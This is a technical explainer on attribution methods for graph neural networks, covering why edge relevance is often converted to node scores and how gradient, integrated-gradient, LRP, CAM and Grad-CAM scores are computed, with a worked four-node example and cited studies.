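# Explaining graph neural networks with feature-based methods: from edge relevance to node scores

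## Graph inputs, graph neural networks and relevance scores

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as input, meaning a set of objects and the connections between them. Chemists use GNNs to predict the properties of molecules, and security researchers use them to look for vulnerabilities in source code. It is hard to tell from a GNN's trained weights why it gave a particular answer, so researchers use explanation methods, which score the parts of the input by how much each contributed. Many of these methods were developed for images and text, where the input is a list of numbers and each number can have its own score. A graph also has connections, and practitioners who apply these methods to graphs often move each connection's score onto the objects at its two ends, so that each object ends up with a single score. Understanding why they do this, and what can go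 wrong, requires knowing what a graph contains and what a GNN does with it.

### Graphs and their features

A graph consists of nodes and edges. An edge joins two nodes and may have a direction. Both nodes and edges can have features, which are numbers that describe them.

In a molecular graph, the atoms are the nodes and the chemical bonds are the edges. A 2021 introduction to GNNs in the online journal Distill describes each atom by four numbers, one each for carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine. The number for the atom's element is 1 and the others are 0, so an oxygen atom is (0, 0, 1, 0). It describes bonds the same way, with one number each for single, double, triple and aromatic, so a double bond is (0, 1, 0, 0). Other models use richer edge features, such as the distance between pairs of atoms, which Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) also included in *Neural Message Passing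 for Quantum Chemistry*.

Source code is a less obvious case, since a program looks like a line of text. But its parts stand in several relations to one another, and each relation yields a graph. Ganz, Härterich and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Discovery*, list four:

- an abstract syntax tree, whose edges follow the grammar of the programming language;
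- a control flow graph, whose edges follow the order in which statements run;
- a data flow graph, whose edges lead from the place where a program declares a variable to the places that use it;
- a program dependence graph, which combines control and data dependencies.

Their small example is a program that allocates space for 40 characters and then reads user input into it without checking the input's length. The program's graph has a node for the statement that reads the input, nodes for the parts of that statement, and separate edge types for syntax, control flow and data dependence.

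Edges in code graphs often have no features beyond their type. For example, *Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (2017) adds an edge from each word or symbol of the program to the next, because the syntax edges don't specify the order of a node's children. These added edges have no measurements attached and inform the network by being present.

The connections are usually written as an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column per node. The entry for two nodes is 1 if an edge joins them and 0 if not, or a weight if some edges count for more than others. For a graph without directions the table is symmetric, because an edge from C to P is also an edge from P to C. A second table, the feature matrix, has one row of features per node. Neither table has a natural row order, so a program may store the same four-node molecule under any of 24 orderings. Distill points out that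 an ordinary neural network that reads the adjacency matrix as a plain block of numbers might well give different answers for different orderings.

### Message passing and readout

GNNs avoid that difficulty by never asking which row a node occupies, only which neighbours it has. The network gives each node an initial list of numbers, usually the node's features, and then repeats a step called message passing. Gilmer and colleagues showed that at least eight earlier models fit one general form of it:

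$$h_v^{t+1} = U_t\Big(h_v^t,\ \sum_{k \in N(v)} M_t(h_v^t, h_k^t, e_{vk})\Big)$$

Here $h_v^t$ stands for the numbers at node $v$ after $t$ steps, $N(v)$ for the set of $v$'s neighbours, and $e_{vk}$ for the features of the edge between $v$ and its neighbour $k$. The message function $M_t$ produces one message for each neighbour, and the node adds them up. The update function $U_t$ then combines the total with the node's current numbers to give its new ones. All nodes update at the same time. Training adjusts the weights inside $M_t$ and $U_t$.

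An edge affects the formula in two ways: its features, if it has any, are an argument of the message function, and its presence determines whether the sum includes a term for that neighbour. These are easy to confuse when reading about "edge importance", and most of the difficulty in explaining GNNs comes from the effect of an edge's presence.

Models differ in how much they use edge features. The gated graph neural networks in many vulnerability detectors learn a separate matrix for each edge type and multiply a neighbour's numbers by the matrix for the connecting edge. The graph convolutional network, a simpler and very common design, uses no edge features. Each layer amounts to the product $AXW$, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix (rescaled so that nodes with many neighbours do not dominate), $X$ is the feature matrix and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights.

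After one step a node's numbers depend on its neighbours, after two steps on its neighbours' neighbours, and so on. The survey *Graph Learning* (2025) gives this dependence on distant nodes as one reason why the predictions of GNNs are hard to explain. In an image classifier, the picture goes in at the first layer and later layers receive only the output of earlier ones. In a GNN, the features also go in at the first layer, but every layer uses the adjacency matrix again. The input graph therefore defines the wiring of the network, and one edge can affect the prediction at several layers. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle and colleagues, 2020) treats this as the central fact about explaining GNNs.

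When the last step is over, each node holds its own numbers. If the task is to classify nodes, a final classifier can read them directly. If the task is to predict one thing about the whole graph, such as whether a molecule dissolves in water, the network needs a readout, a function that turns the numbers of all the nodes into one prediction:

$$\hat{y} = R(\{h_v^T \mid v \in G\})$$

with $T$ the number of steps and $G$ the graph. The readout must give the same result in whatever order the nodes arrive. Addition has this property, and *Neural Message Passing with Edge Updates for Predicting Properties of Molecules* (2018) mentions summing over the nodes as a frequent choice. Averages and maxima have it too.

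### Relevance, and why graphs are awkward for it

Relevance is a number that measures how much one part of the input contributed to a prediction. For vector inputs, *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines an attribution method as a function $\phi$ that takes a model $f$ and an input $x$ of $d$ numbers and returns $d$ scores, where $\phi(x, f)_j$ is the score of the $j$-th number. A large positive score marks a feature as important for the output. Some methods also constrain the sum of the scores. For example, integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), compares the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image, and gives the features scores that add up exactly to the difference between the model's outputs for the two.

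The definition specifies the form of relevance scores but not their values. Taimeskhanov and Garreau note that established methods give conflicting scores for the same model and input, and that there is no generally accepted theory of the correct explanation. A relevance score therefore depends on the method used, so it makes little sense to speak of *the* relevance of an atom.

The definition also assumes that the input has $d$ coordinates and that each one always means the same thing. In a model that assesses loan applications, the third number may be income for every applicant. Images scaled to the same size come close to meeting this assumption, but graphs do not. One molecule may have five atoms and another thirty, and the third row of the feature matrix belongs to whichever atom the file lists third. A connection is also either present or absent, with no intermediate value.

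The first two of these differences cause little trouble. A method can score every entry in one graph's feature matrix even if the next graph's matrix has a different number of entries, and reordering the nodes simply reorders the scores. The binary nature of edges causes more trouble. The survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples of image techniques that suffer from it. One gradually adjusts the pixels of an image to find the image that activates a classifier most strongly, but a table of zeros and ones cannot be adjusted gradually. The other learns a mask that dims the unimportant regions of an image, but a dimmed edge, with an entry of 0.4 for example, does not occur in any graph in the data.

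A more basic problem is that a method that scores features cannot score a connection that carries no feature. It keeps the adjacency matrix fixed and divides the credit among the entries of the feature matrix. Baldassarre and Azizpour (2019) drew attention to this early on in *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks*. They observe that an image is a perfectly regular graph in which each pixel has edges to the pixels around it, so a heatmap that highlights a group of pixels implicitly highlights their connections too. When the connections are irregular, readers cannot infer the edges from the nodes in this way.

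Their test problem concerns a group of people, some sick and some immune, with directed edges for the relationships between them. Each edge has a feature that marks the relationship as virtual or not, and the disease passes only along edges that are not virtual. One of their methods, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the network's output back through the network layer by layer. When used to explain why the network had predicted that a certain person would fall ill, it gave positive relevance to the sick neighbour and to the fact that the connecting edge was not virtual. It could score the edge because the edge had a feature. If the data contained no virtual relationships, and therefore no such feature, the disease would spread along the same edges and they would matter just as much to the outcome, but the input would hold no number for the method to score.

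Baldassarre and Azizpour extend the claim to edges whose features are all identical, which goes a little too far. If the model multiplies each message by the edge's feature, changing that feature still changes the output, even if it equals 1 on every edge. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard way to use this, which is to treat the adjacency matrix as a further input and regard every edge as having a weight of 1. This supplies the missing coordinate, but it is artificial, since it only takes the values 0 and 1 in an unweighted graph. A score for it also describes the edge's weight, when the user may have wanted to know about the edge itself.

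Yuan and colleagues add the extreme case of data sets whose nodes have no labels, where the structure of the graph alone determines the right answer. Scores for individual nodes may then mean nothing, because there is nothing about the individual nodes to explain.

### Feature-based and graph-specific methods

Explanation methods for GNNs are either feature-based or graph-specific. Feature-based methods, which Ganz and colleagues call graph-agnostic, score input features or activations inside the network, and they work on any network that takes a vector as input. Examples are integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and the plain gradient of the output with respect to the features. Graph-specific methods came later and usually score edges, subgraphs or walks. (A walk follows edges from node to node and may revisit nodes.) GNNExplainer (2019) learns a mask over the adjacency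 matrix and keeps the edges that best preserve the prediction. Schnake and colleagues' GNN-LRP scores walks.

The groups of methods differ less than their names suggest. GNN-LRP repeatedly applies layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature-based method, along each walk. He, Rafiey and colleagues prove that for a GNN with a single linear layer, GNNExplainer's objective is optimal when the explanation keeps exactly those neighbours whose feature times its gradient is positive, and a feature-based method would find the same neighbours. The groups do differ in the kind of object they score, so one cannot directly compare a list of node features with a list of walks. Ganz and colleagues therefore converted the results of all twelve methods in their study into node scores.

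### The four-node example

A very small graph is enough to show how the scores and conversions behave. It has a centre node C and three outer nodes, P, Q and R. The only edges join C to each outer node. Each node has one feature, which is 1 for P and 0 for C, Q and R. The edges have no features.

The network has two message-passing steps. In each step, every node's number becomes the sum of its neighbours' numbers. All weights are 1, and there are no biases (constants added regardless of the input) or self-loops, so a node's own number is not included in the sum. The readout adds up the four final numbers. Apart from the readout, this is the kind of linear, sum-aggregating network that He, Rafiey and colleagues use for part of their theory.

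| Node | At the start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| P | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In the first step, the value of C becomes the sum of the values of P, Q and R, which is 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. The only neighbour of each outer node is C, which starts at 0, so P changes from 1 to 0 and Q and R stay at 0. In the second step, P, Q and R each become 1, because C is now 1, and C becomes 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. The output is the sum of all four values, 0 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

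Counting walks gives the same output, 3. P is the only node with a nonzero feature, so every contribution to the output starts there. A two-step walk from P must go to C first, and from C it can go to P, Q or R. The three walks, P–C–P, P–C–Q and P–C–R, each contribute 1.

For later use it helps to have the output as a formula. Write $x_P$ for the feature of P, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the weights of the edges C–P, C–Q and C–R. With the other features at 0, C holds $a x_P$ after the first step, and the outer nodes hold $a^2 x_P$, $ab\,x_P$ and $ac\,x_P$ after the second. The output is

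$$f = x_P\,(a^2 + ab + ac)$$

which is 3 when $x_P$ and all the weights equal 1. The three terms are the three walks. The formula is linear in the feature but not in the weights: $a$ appears squared, because the walk P–C–P crosses the same edge twice, and it appears in the other two terms as well. The feature of C does not appear in the formula, since its value here is 0, although all three walks pass through C.

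## Why explanations of graphs are often given as node scores

Ganz and colleagues give only brief reasons for converting every result into node scores. Spelled out in full, the case for doing so has three premises:

- The node is what the user can act on, such as a statement in a program, an atom in a molecule or a person in a network.
- Feature-based methods already produce numbers that belong to nodes.
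- Researchers can compare explanation methods only if all the methods answer in the same unit.

Each premise is true of some tasks and networks, and none is true of all of them.

### What the user can act on

Ganz and colleagues call the node the primitive element of a code graph and ask which nodes matter for finding vulnerabilities. This is sensible because a reviewer can find a node that represents a statement in the file and rewrite it, while an edge meaning that one statement runs after another is not written anywhere in the file.

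Chemists have a similar reason for using node scores. *Homogeneous catalyst graph neural network* describes a tool for improving ligands, the molecules that bind to a metal catalyst and steer the reaction. The tool predicts how strongly a catalyst favours one of two mirror-image products. It estimates each atom's contribution with Shapley values, which average the change a part makes to the output over many combinations of the other parts. In banking, *ChequeMark* (2026) presents a fraud detection system that calculates how much removing one of a client's transaction partners from the graph changes the client's fraud probability. A fraud officer can look up and investigate a transaction partner. Removing a partner also removes all of its edges, so this kind of node score takes account of connections, unlike a score computed from the node's features alone.

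In other tasks, the explanation is a connection between nodes. *SEFraud* (2024) reports a case from a fraud detector. Staff at the Chinese bank ICBC checked the detector's results by hand. The most important edge behind one flagged entity was its equity link to another known fraudster. A node score would have identified the second fraudster but not the shared ownership. An investigator will find the link quickly if it is the only one between the two, but two businesses may be connected in a dozen ways, and a node score wouldn't show which connection mattered.

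Data flow raises the same problem in code. Ganz and colleagues observe that one can look for vulnerabilities by following edges from nodes that a user controls to security-critical calls such as memcpy, which copies memory. The reviewer will edit a statement, but the statement is dangerous because of the path it lies on. In chemistry, *Odor-Sight*, a web platform for predicting odorant activity, scores bonds instead of atoms on the grounds that interactions between atoms define a molecule's stability and reactivity. This rationale is plausible, but it isn't evidence that chemists do better with bond scores. *Global explanation supervision for Graph Neural Networks* argues more generally that edge explanations can be more meaningful when the experts' own annotations describe relationships.

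A graph's designer can sometimes avoid the problem. A payment is naturally an edge between two accounts, but *Enhancing Financial Fraud Detection with Human-in-the-Loop Feedback and Feedback Propagation* (2024) makes each transaction a node, with an email address, a phone number and payment details as its features. Node scores then describe transactions. This helps only if the designer knows, before training the model, what its users will want to act on.

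### Numbers that already belong to nodes

A method that scores the entries of the feature matrix only has to combine the scores in each node's row to get a node score. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *EiG-Search* that GNNs have hidden embeddings for nodes (the lists of numbers that each node holds between layers) but none for edges. Grad-CAM, an image method that multiplies hidden activations by their gradients, can therefore score nodes directly but not edges.

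This is true of most common designs but not of all GNNs. The networks that Baldassarre and Azizpour studied update a list of numbers for each edge as well as for each node. Other networks merge atoms into larger groups partway through, which is called hierarchical pooling. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* rules out integrated gradients for one such network because the method depends on a one-to-one correspondence between input and output dimensions. This objection seems too strong for gradients with respect to the input features, which exist whenever the network is differentiable. It is fair for methods that use hidden activations after the merger, when a row of activations no longer represents one atom.

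At most, this premise shows that node scores are convenient. Edge scores are not much harder to get if we treat the adjacency matrix as an input. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni et al., 2026) tested eight explanation methods that score both features and edges, six of which were general methods not designed for graphs.

### Comparing methods in one unit

Ganz and colleagues needed a common unit to compare explanation methods. One of their criteria removes the highest-scored nodes and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. Another perturbs the graph's edges and measures how many of the top 10% of nodes stay in the top 10%. A method that returns walks can be tested in either way only after its walks are converted into a ranking of nodes.

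Converting explanations to node scores discards information that some methods were designed to show. In the four-node example, GNN-LRP would return three scored walks, but node scores do not record the order in which a walk visits its nodes. If GNN-LRP then does badly in a test, the test does not show whether the method or the conversion is at fault.

A common unit is also not the only way to make a comparison. *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks* describes a generator of artificial graphs that come with three separate answer keys, for nodes, node features and edges, so that different kinds of method can each face a suitable key. Nerini and colleagues need no answer key. Their pertinence measure is the share of steps at which changing the input in the method's order of importance lowers the output faster than changing it in a random order. They remove edges when testing edge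 scores and substitute feature values when testing feature scores. A random ranking should get about 0.5. Some of their results for node classification were:

| Method | Pertinence of feature scores | Pertinence of edge scores |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Input × gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 |

The two columns come from different procedures, so the rankings within each column are more informative than the differences between columns. GNNExplainer ranked third of eight on features but seventh on edges, which a single score per method would not have shown. The same two methods ranked highest in both columns, however, so someone who only wanted the best method would have chosen well using either column.

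Methods can be compared without a common unit, but a common unit lets a study compare more of them. The benchmark kept the units separate and required each method to return both kinds of score. This and its other entry criteria excluded GNN-LRP, PGExplainer and SubgraphX. Ganz and colleagues' conversion let them include GNN-LRP and PGExplainer.

### Node-induced and edge-induced subgraphs

Users who have node scores often want to see the top-scoring nodes as a subgraph. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) even holds that the proper explanation of a GNN is "a subgraph rather than a saliency map", where a saliency map is a picture of scores. Turning scores into a subgraph requires deciding which edges to include.

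A node-induced subgraph consists of the chosen nodes and every edge of the original graph that joins two of them. An edge-induced subgraph consists of the chosen edges and the nodes at their ends. The difference shows up if the four-node example gains an edge between P and Q:

```
P ------- Q
 \       /
  \     /
   \   /
     C
     |
     R
```

Suppose the right explanation is the path P–C–Q. Choosing the edges C–P and C–Q gives exactly that path, but no choice of nodes does. Choosing P, C and Q also includes the edge P–Q, which completes the triangle. In the example, this extra edge raises the network's output from 2 to 4.

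Choosing nodes can also leave too few edges. P and R have no edge between them, so selecting only those two gives a subgraph of two isolated nodes, and the reader has to guess what connects them.

Lu and colleagues turn these two problems into definitions. They define an explanation's intuitiveness as the share of its separate pieces that contain at least one edge. P and R score 0, while an edge-induced subgraph always scores 1 because every node in it belongs to an edge. Their theorem that edge-induced subgraphs are at least as intuitive as node-induced ones follows from this definition, without evidence about what people find intuitive. The definition also penalizes good single-node explanations. In Baldassarre and Azizpour's infection task, a healthy person who is immune stays healthy regardless of their contacts, but no edge-induced subgraph can consist of that person alone.

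The argument from what they call exhaustiveness is better. This is the share of all connected subgraphs with at least one edge that a technique is able to produce. Choosing edges can produce all of them. Choosing nodes misses some whenever the graph contains a cycle, and simple counting shows how much this depends on the graph:

| Graph | Connected subgraphs | Available by choosing nodes |
|---|---|---|
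| The original four-node example | 7 | 7 |
| A triangle | 7 | 4 |
| A ring of six atoms | 31 | 25 |
| Four nodes, all joined to each other | 60 | 11 |

The loss is zero for a graph without cycles and modest for one with a single ring, so it should be a minor concern for many small molecules, but it is serious for densely connected graphs.

### EiG-Search and later work

EiG-Search, the method that Lu and colleagues build on this argument, has two stages. It first scores each edge by what happens when the edge is gone:

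$$s(E_t) = \frac{f(A) - f(A^t)}{|A - A^t|}$$

Here $f$ is the model's output for the class in question, $E_t$ is the edge (or set of edges) being scored, and $A^t$ is the adjacency matrix with those edges set to a baseline weight, normally 0. The denominator measures how much the matrix has changed.

The second stage sorts the edges by score and tries the subgraphs made of the top two edges, the top three, and so on. It keeps the one with the highest overall fidelity. Lu and colleagues define this as the fall in output when the explanation is removed, minus the fall when only the explanation is kept. The output on the full graph cancels, which leaves

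$$\text{overall fidelity} = f(\text{explanation alone}) - f(\text{graph without the explanation})$$

A molecule with 30 bonds has about a billion subsets of bonds, and this search looks at 28 of them.

The search also chooses a separate size for each explanation. Lu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects nitro groups (NO₂). Nitrobenzene has one group and p-dinitrobenzene has two at opposite ends, so neither a fixed size nor a single connected piece suits both. This is a good argument for a flexible size but not for choosing edges over nodes, because choosing the six atoms of the two nitro groups would work equally well.

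Lu and colleagues compared EiG-Search with nine other methods on four graph classification data sets and report that it had the highest overall fidelity on all of them. It was also fast, taking 0.14 seconds per molecule on the Mutagenicity data set, against 1.44 for GNNExplainer and about 420 for SubgraphX, which searches over node-induced subgraphs. On three node classification tasks with known answers, EiG-Search scored 0.999, 0.996 and 0.947, where 1 is perfect. RCExplainer scored 0.998, 0.995 and 0.995, which was clearly better on the third task.

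The fidelity results need some caution, because EiG-Search selects its explanations by the same measure used to judge them. Lu and colleagues partly address this by adding their search to five of the other methods. All five improved, but EiG-Search stayed ahead. The same experiment weakens the case for edges, because integrated gradients, used to choose edges, did slightly worse than two simpler gradient methods used to choose nodes. The scoring method evidently matters at least as much as whether it is applied to nodes or edges.

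He, Rafiey and colleagues later proved that, for a single edge in an unweighted graph and a baseline of 0, the EiG-Search score equals the score from occlusion, an old technique that deletes one part of the input and records the change in the output. Deleting edges one at a time gives a good ranking for a test that deletes edges, which is perhaps unsurprising because both measure the effect of deletion.

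*GISExplainer* (2024) argues that edges can interact negatively, so the importance of a subgraph may not follow from the importance of its edges. This is less of a problem for EiG-Search than for methods that add up scores, because EiG-Search runs the model on each candidate subgraph, but it still builds every candidate from a ranking of single edges. *GISExplainer* also objects that a set of important edges may not be connected. Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection*, share this concern and propose building better-connected subgraphs greedily from the highest-weighted edges. Connectedness seems a reasonable requirement for malware, where an analyst wants to follow the execution of a program, but requiring it would be a mistake for the two nitro groups.

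Matching the size of two explanations does not make them comparable. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) compares GNNExplainer and SubgraphX at the same number of edges on each graph, but cautions that the explanations are not equivalent, because SubgraphX had to include whatever edges came with the nodes it selected.

### Choosing a unit

A practitioner can choose between node scores and edge relevance by considering which would change what the user does next. If the user would do the same thing given two explanations with the same node scores but different edge relevance, node scores are enough.

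A fraud officer who is deciding which of a client's partners to investigate needs only node scores. Once the investigation starts, the officer also needs to know whether the link is a payment or shared ownership, because the records to request are different. In the small program with the unchecked input, the repair goes in the statement that reads the input, so the reviewer needs only a high score for that node. In a larger program, where several variables reach the same call to memcpy, the reviewer needs information about edges to tell which variable carries the unchecked input.

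The best unit to score by this test can also be larger than a node or an edge. *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* found that atom scores for solubility can vary substantially within a single functional group, which makes it hard to use them to decide how to change the molecule. A chemist who plans to replace the whole group needs one score for it.

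## From feature relevance to node scores

A feature-based method produces a table with one row per node and one column per feature (or hidden activation). Scoring the nodes requires reducing each row to a single number. The methods differ in how they compute the entries and in which layer of the network the table describes.

Pope, Kolouri and colleagues adapted several of these methods to graph convolutional networks in *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), including gradient maps, CAM, Grad-CAM and excitation backpropagation. Since an image is a regular graph, a formula that sums over pixels can sum over nodes instead. They tested the methods on molecules and on scene graphs, where the nodes are objects in a photograph and the edges are relationships between them. The same group had already looked for the parts of molecules that determine chemical properties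 in *Discovering Molecular Functional Groups Using Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018). Baldassarre and Azizpour adapted guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2019. *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* (2025) credits Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues with adapting integrated gradients in *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*.

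In the formulas below, $f$ is the network's output for the class of interest, usually the logit, which is the raw score before softmax converts the class scores to probabilities. $X$ is the feature matrix, and $x_{n,j}$ is feature $j$ of node $n$. All the methods keep the adjacency matrix fixed.

### Gradients

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_{n,j}$ measures how fast the output changes as one feature of one node increases slightly. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all nodes and features in one backward pass. In a GNN this pass runs back along the edges, so if the network classifies a single node after two message-passing steps, only nodes within two edges of it can have a nonzero gradient.

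A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributed to it. In Baldassarre and Azizpour's infection task, a healthy person catches the disease from a sick neighbour. The gradient gave high relevance to the person's own "sick" feature, because the network would have predicted a worse infection if the person had been sicker at the start. This describes the network correctly, but it is a strange explanation of why a healthy person fell ill. Yuan and colleagues add the problem of saturation. Where the output has levelled off, small changes to the input barely change it, so gradients are close to zero even for the features that brought the output to that level.

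Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature:

$$r_{n,j} = x_{n,j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{n,j}}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input matters most for features that are mostly zeros. For example, if an oxygen atom has the features (0, 0, 1, 0), its gradient has four entries, three of which describe how the output would change if the atom became slightly more like carbon, nitrogen or fluorine. Multiplying by the input removes those three. It also gives any feature with the value 0 a score of 0, even when the feature's absence matters.

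SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $m$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$r_{n,j} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{n,j}}(X + Z_k)$$

where $Z_k$ is a table of normally distributed noise. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) gives the reason: gradients can change rapidly with small perturbations, so a local average should be more stable. The user has to choose the size of the noise. Ganz and colleagues used 50 copies and a standard deviation of 0.15 for code graphs. *Interpretability of Graph Neural Networks to Assess Effects of Global Change Drivers* instead sets the standard deviation of each feature's noise to 10% of that feature's range across the nodes. This seems the better default when features have different scales, since 0.15 would swamp a feature that runs from 0 to 0.1 and hardly touch one that runs into the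 hundreds. Neither choice avoids the fact that noise turns an oxygen atom into something like (0.1, −0.05, 1.1, 0.02), which is not an atom.

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient through a ReLU if the number that went into it was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the gradient to be positive:

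$$g_{\text{in}} = \begin{cases} g_{\text{out}} & \text{if } z > 0 \text{ and } g_{\text{out}} > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the ReLU's input on the forward pass, and $g_{\text{out}}$ is the gradient arriving from the output side. The scores concentrate on features that raise the output, and the method can miss features that lower it. In one of Baldassarre and Azizpour's cases, an immune person stays healthy among sick contacts. Both the gradient and LRP identified the immunity as important, but guided backpropagation did not, because immunity lowers the predicted infection.

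### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging gradients along a straight path from a baseline $X'$ to the input:

$$\phi_{n,j} = (x_{n,j} - x'_{n,j}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(X' + \tau (X - X')\big)}{\partial x_{n,j}}\, d\tau$$

Suppose the output equals a single feature $x$ up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0. Integrated gradients instead uses the average gradient on the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

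The path has to change the features of all nodes together. *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2022) and the benchmark *BAGEL* (2022) write the formula with only one node's features, and a programmer could take this to mean that the other nodes' features stay fixed. Suppose the output is the product of two nodes' features, both equal to 1. Moving both features from 0 to 1 together gives each node a score of 1/2, and the scores add up to the output of 1. Moving one at a time while the other stays at 1 gives each node a score of 1, for a total of 2.

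Ganz and colleagues set all node features to zero in their baseline to get a very low prediction. *BAGEL* allows all zeros or all ones. In both cases, the baseline graph keeps its edges. If a network with bias terms can recognize a ring of atoms from the edges alone, the baseline output already includes part of the network's prediction, and no node receives credit for that part.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and excitation backpropagation

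As LRP moves back through the layers from the output, each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. With $a_i$ for the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ for the weight from $i$ to $j$ and $b_j$ for the bias of $j$, the common $\epsilon$-rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j} + b_j + \epsilon}\, R_j$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a node's number is the sum of 3 from one neighbour and 1 from another, three quarters of its relevance goes to one and a quarter to the other. (Baldassarre and Azizpour print this rule with positive contributions only. Their results include negative relevance for a positive prediction, which that version could not produce, so they presumably used the signed one.)

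In a graph convolution, the weight between two units is an entry of the adjacency matrix times an entry of $W$. Yuan and colleagues explain that LRP treats the adjacency matrix as part of the model, like the trained weights. Edges then determine where relevance goes but receive none themselves. If they received a share, the node scores would no longer sum to the output.

Baldassarre and Azizpour note that their LRP scores don't sum exactly to the prediction because biases receive a share of the relevance. Without biases, LRP is closely related to the gradient methods. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) cites a proof that gradient times input equals $\epsilon$-LRP when all biases and the baseline are zero.

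LRP also can't assign relevance to a feature whose value is 0, because the numerator is then 0. Baldassarre and Azizpour worked around this by coding yes-or-no features as +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. When a person stayed healthy, LRP could then assign relevance to the fact that they had not been sick at the start.

The way a node combines its messages affects all methods that use a backward pass. If the node takes the maximum instead of the sum, only the largest message gets any gradient or relevance. Baldassarre and Azizpour give an example of a healthy person with two sick neighbours, in which every method they tried found only one of them. With sum aggregation the methods found both, but a network using sums wrongly predicted that an immune person with many sick contacts would fall ill. They suggest keeping the maximum and passing relevance to every input that would have led to a similar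 prediction if it had been the largest.

Excitation backpropagation uses a similar division but describes it as probability. The class of interest starts with probability 1, and each unit passes its probability back through positive weights only:

$$P(a_i) = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, P(a_j)$$

where $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Pope and colleagues split each graph convolution into an averaging step over neighbours and a small network applied to each node separately, and derive a backward rule for each. They then average the probabilities over a node's input features. Yuan and colleagues point out that the calculation is very similar to a version of LRP that keeps only positive contributions. It can't show evidence against a class, and because the probabilities in the feature table sum to 1 whatever the size of the output, it doesn't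 show how strong the prediction was either.

### CAM and Grad-CAM

Class activation mapping (CAM) scores the numbers that nodes hold after the last message-passing step. It needs a network that averages these numbers over the $N$ nodes and feeds the averages directly into a linear classifier. Write $F_{k,n}$ for the $k$-th number at node $n$ and $w_k$ for the classifier's weight on it. Apart from any bias, the class score is

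$$f = \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{N}\sum_n F_{k,n} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \Big(\sum_k w_k F_{k,n}\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the CAM score of node $n$, so the class score is the average of the node scores. Pope and colleagues then apply a ReLU, which sets the negative scores to 0, and the average then no longer equals the class score.

The ReLU also affects comparisons between classes. Pope and colleagues measured how much the highlighted nodes differ between two classes. On five two-class tasks, this difference reached almost 100% for CAM and stayed below 1% for the gradient method. Much of the gap between the methods probably follows from their formulas. A two-class classifier tends to learn nearly opposite weights for its two classes, so a node with a positive CAM score for one has a negative score for the other, which the ReLU removes. The gradient method applies its ReLU to each feature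 separately, and almost every node has at least one feature with a positive gradient for each class.

Grad-CAM removes the restriction on the classifier by using gradients in place of its weights:

$$\alpha_k^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \frac{\partial f}{\partial F^l_{k,n}}, \qquad L[l,n] = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^l F^l_{k,n}\Big)$$

Here $l$ is the layer. For a network that meets CAM's requirements, Grad-CAM at the last layer gives the same result as CAM, up to a constant factor.

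The name refers to two slightly different calculations. Pope and colleagues average the gradients over all nodes, as above, while Longa and colleagues use each node's own gradient. At the last layer, both give the same scores if the readout is an average or a sum, because every node then has the same gradient. They differ if the readout takes the maximum. A node that supplies none of the maxima then has a gradient of zero, so its score is zero under the second method, but the averaged gradient can still give it a positive score.

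Grad-CAM can use any layer, and researchers have chosen different ones. Pope and colleagues tested both the last layer and an average over all layers. *Quantifying Explainers of Graph Neural Networks in Computational Pathology* (2020) averages over all layers to get smoother scores. *Unveiling Molecular Moieties through Hierarchical Grad-CAM Graph Explainability* (2024) adds the scores from layers 1, 3 and 7 of a seven-layer network, rescales the totals to between 0 and 1, and keeps the atoms that score above 0.7.

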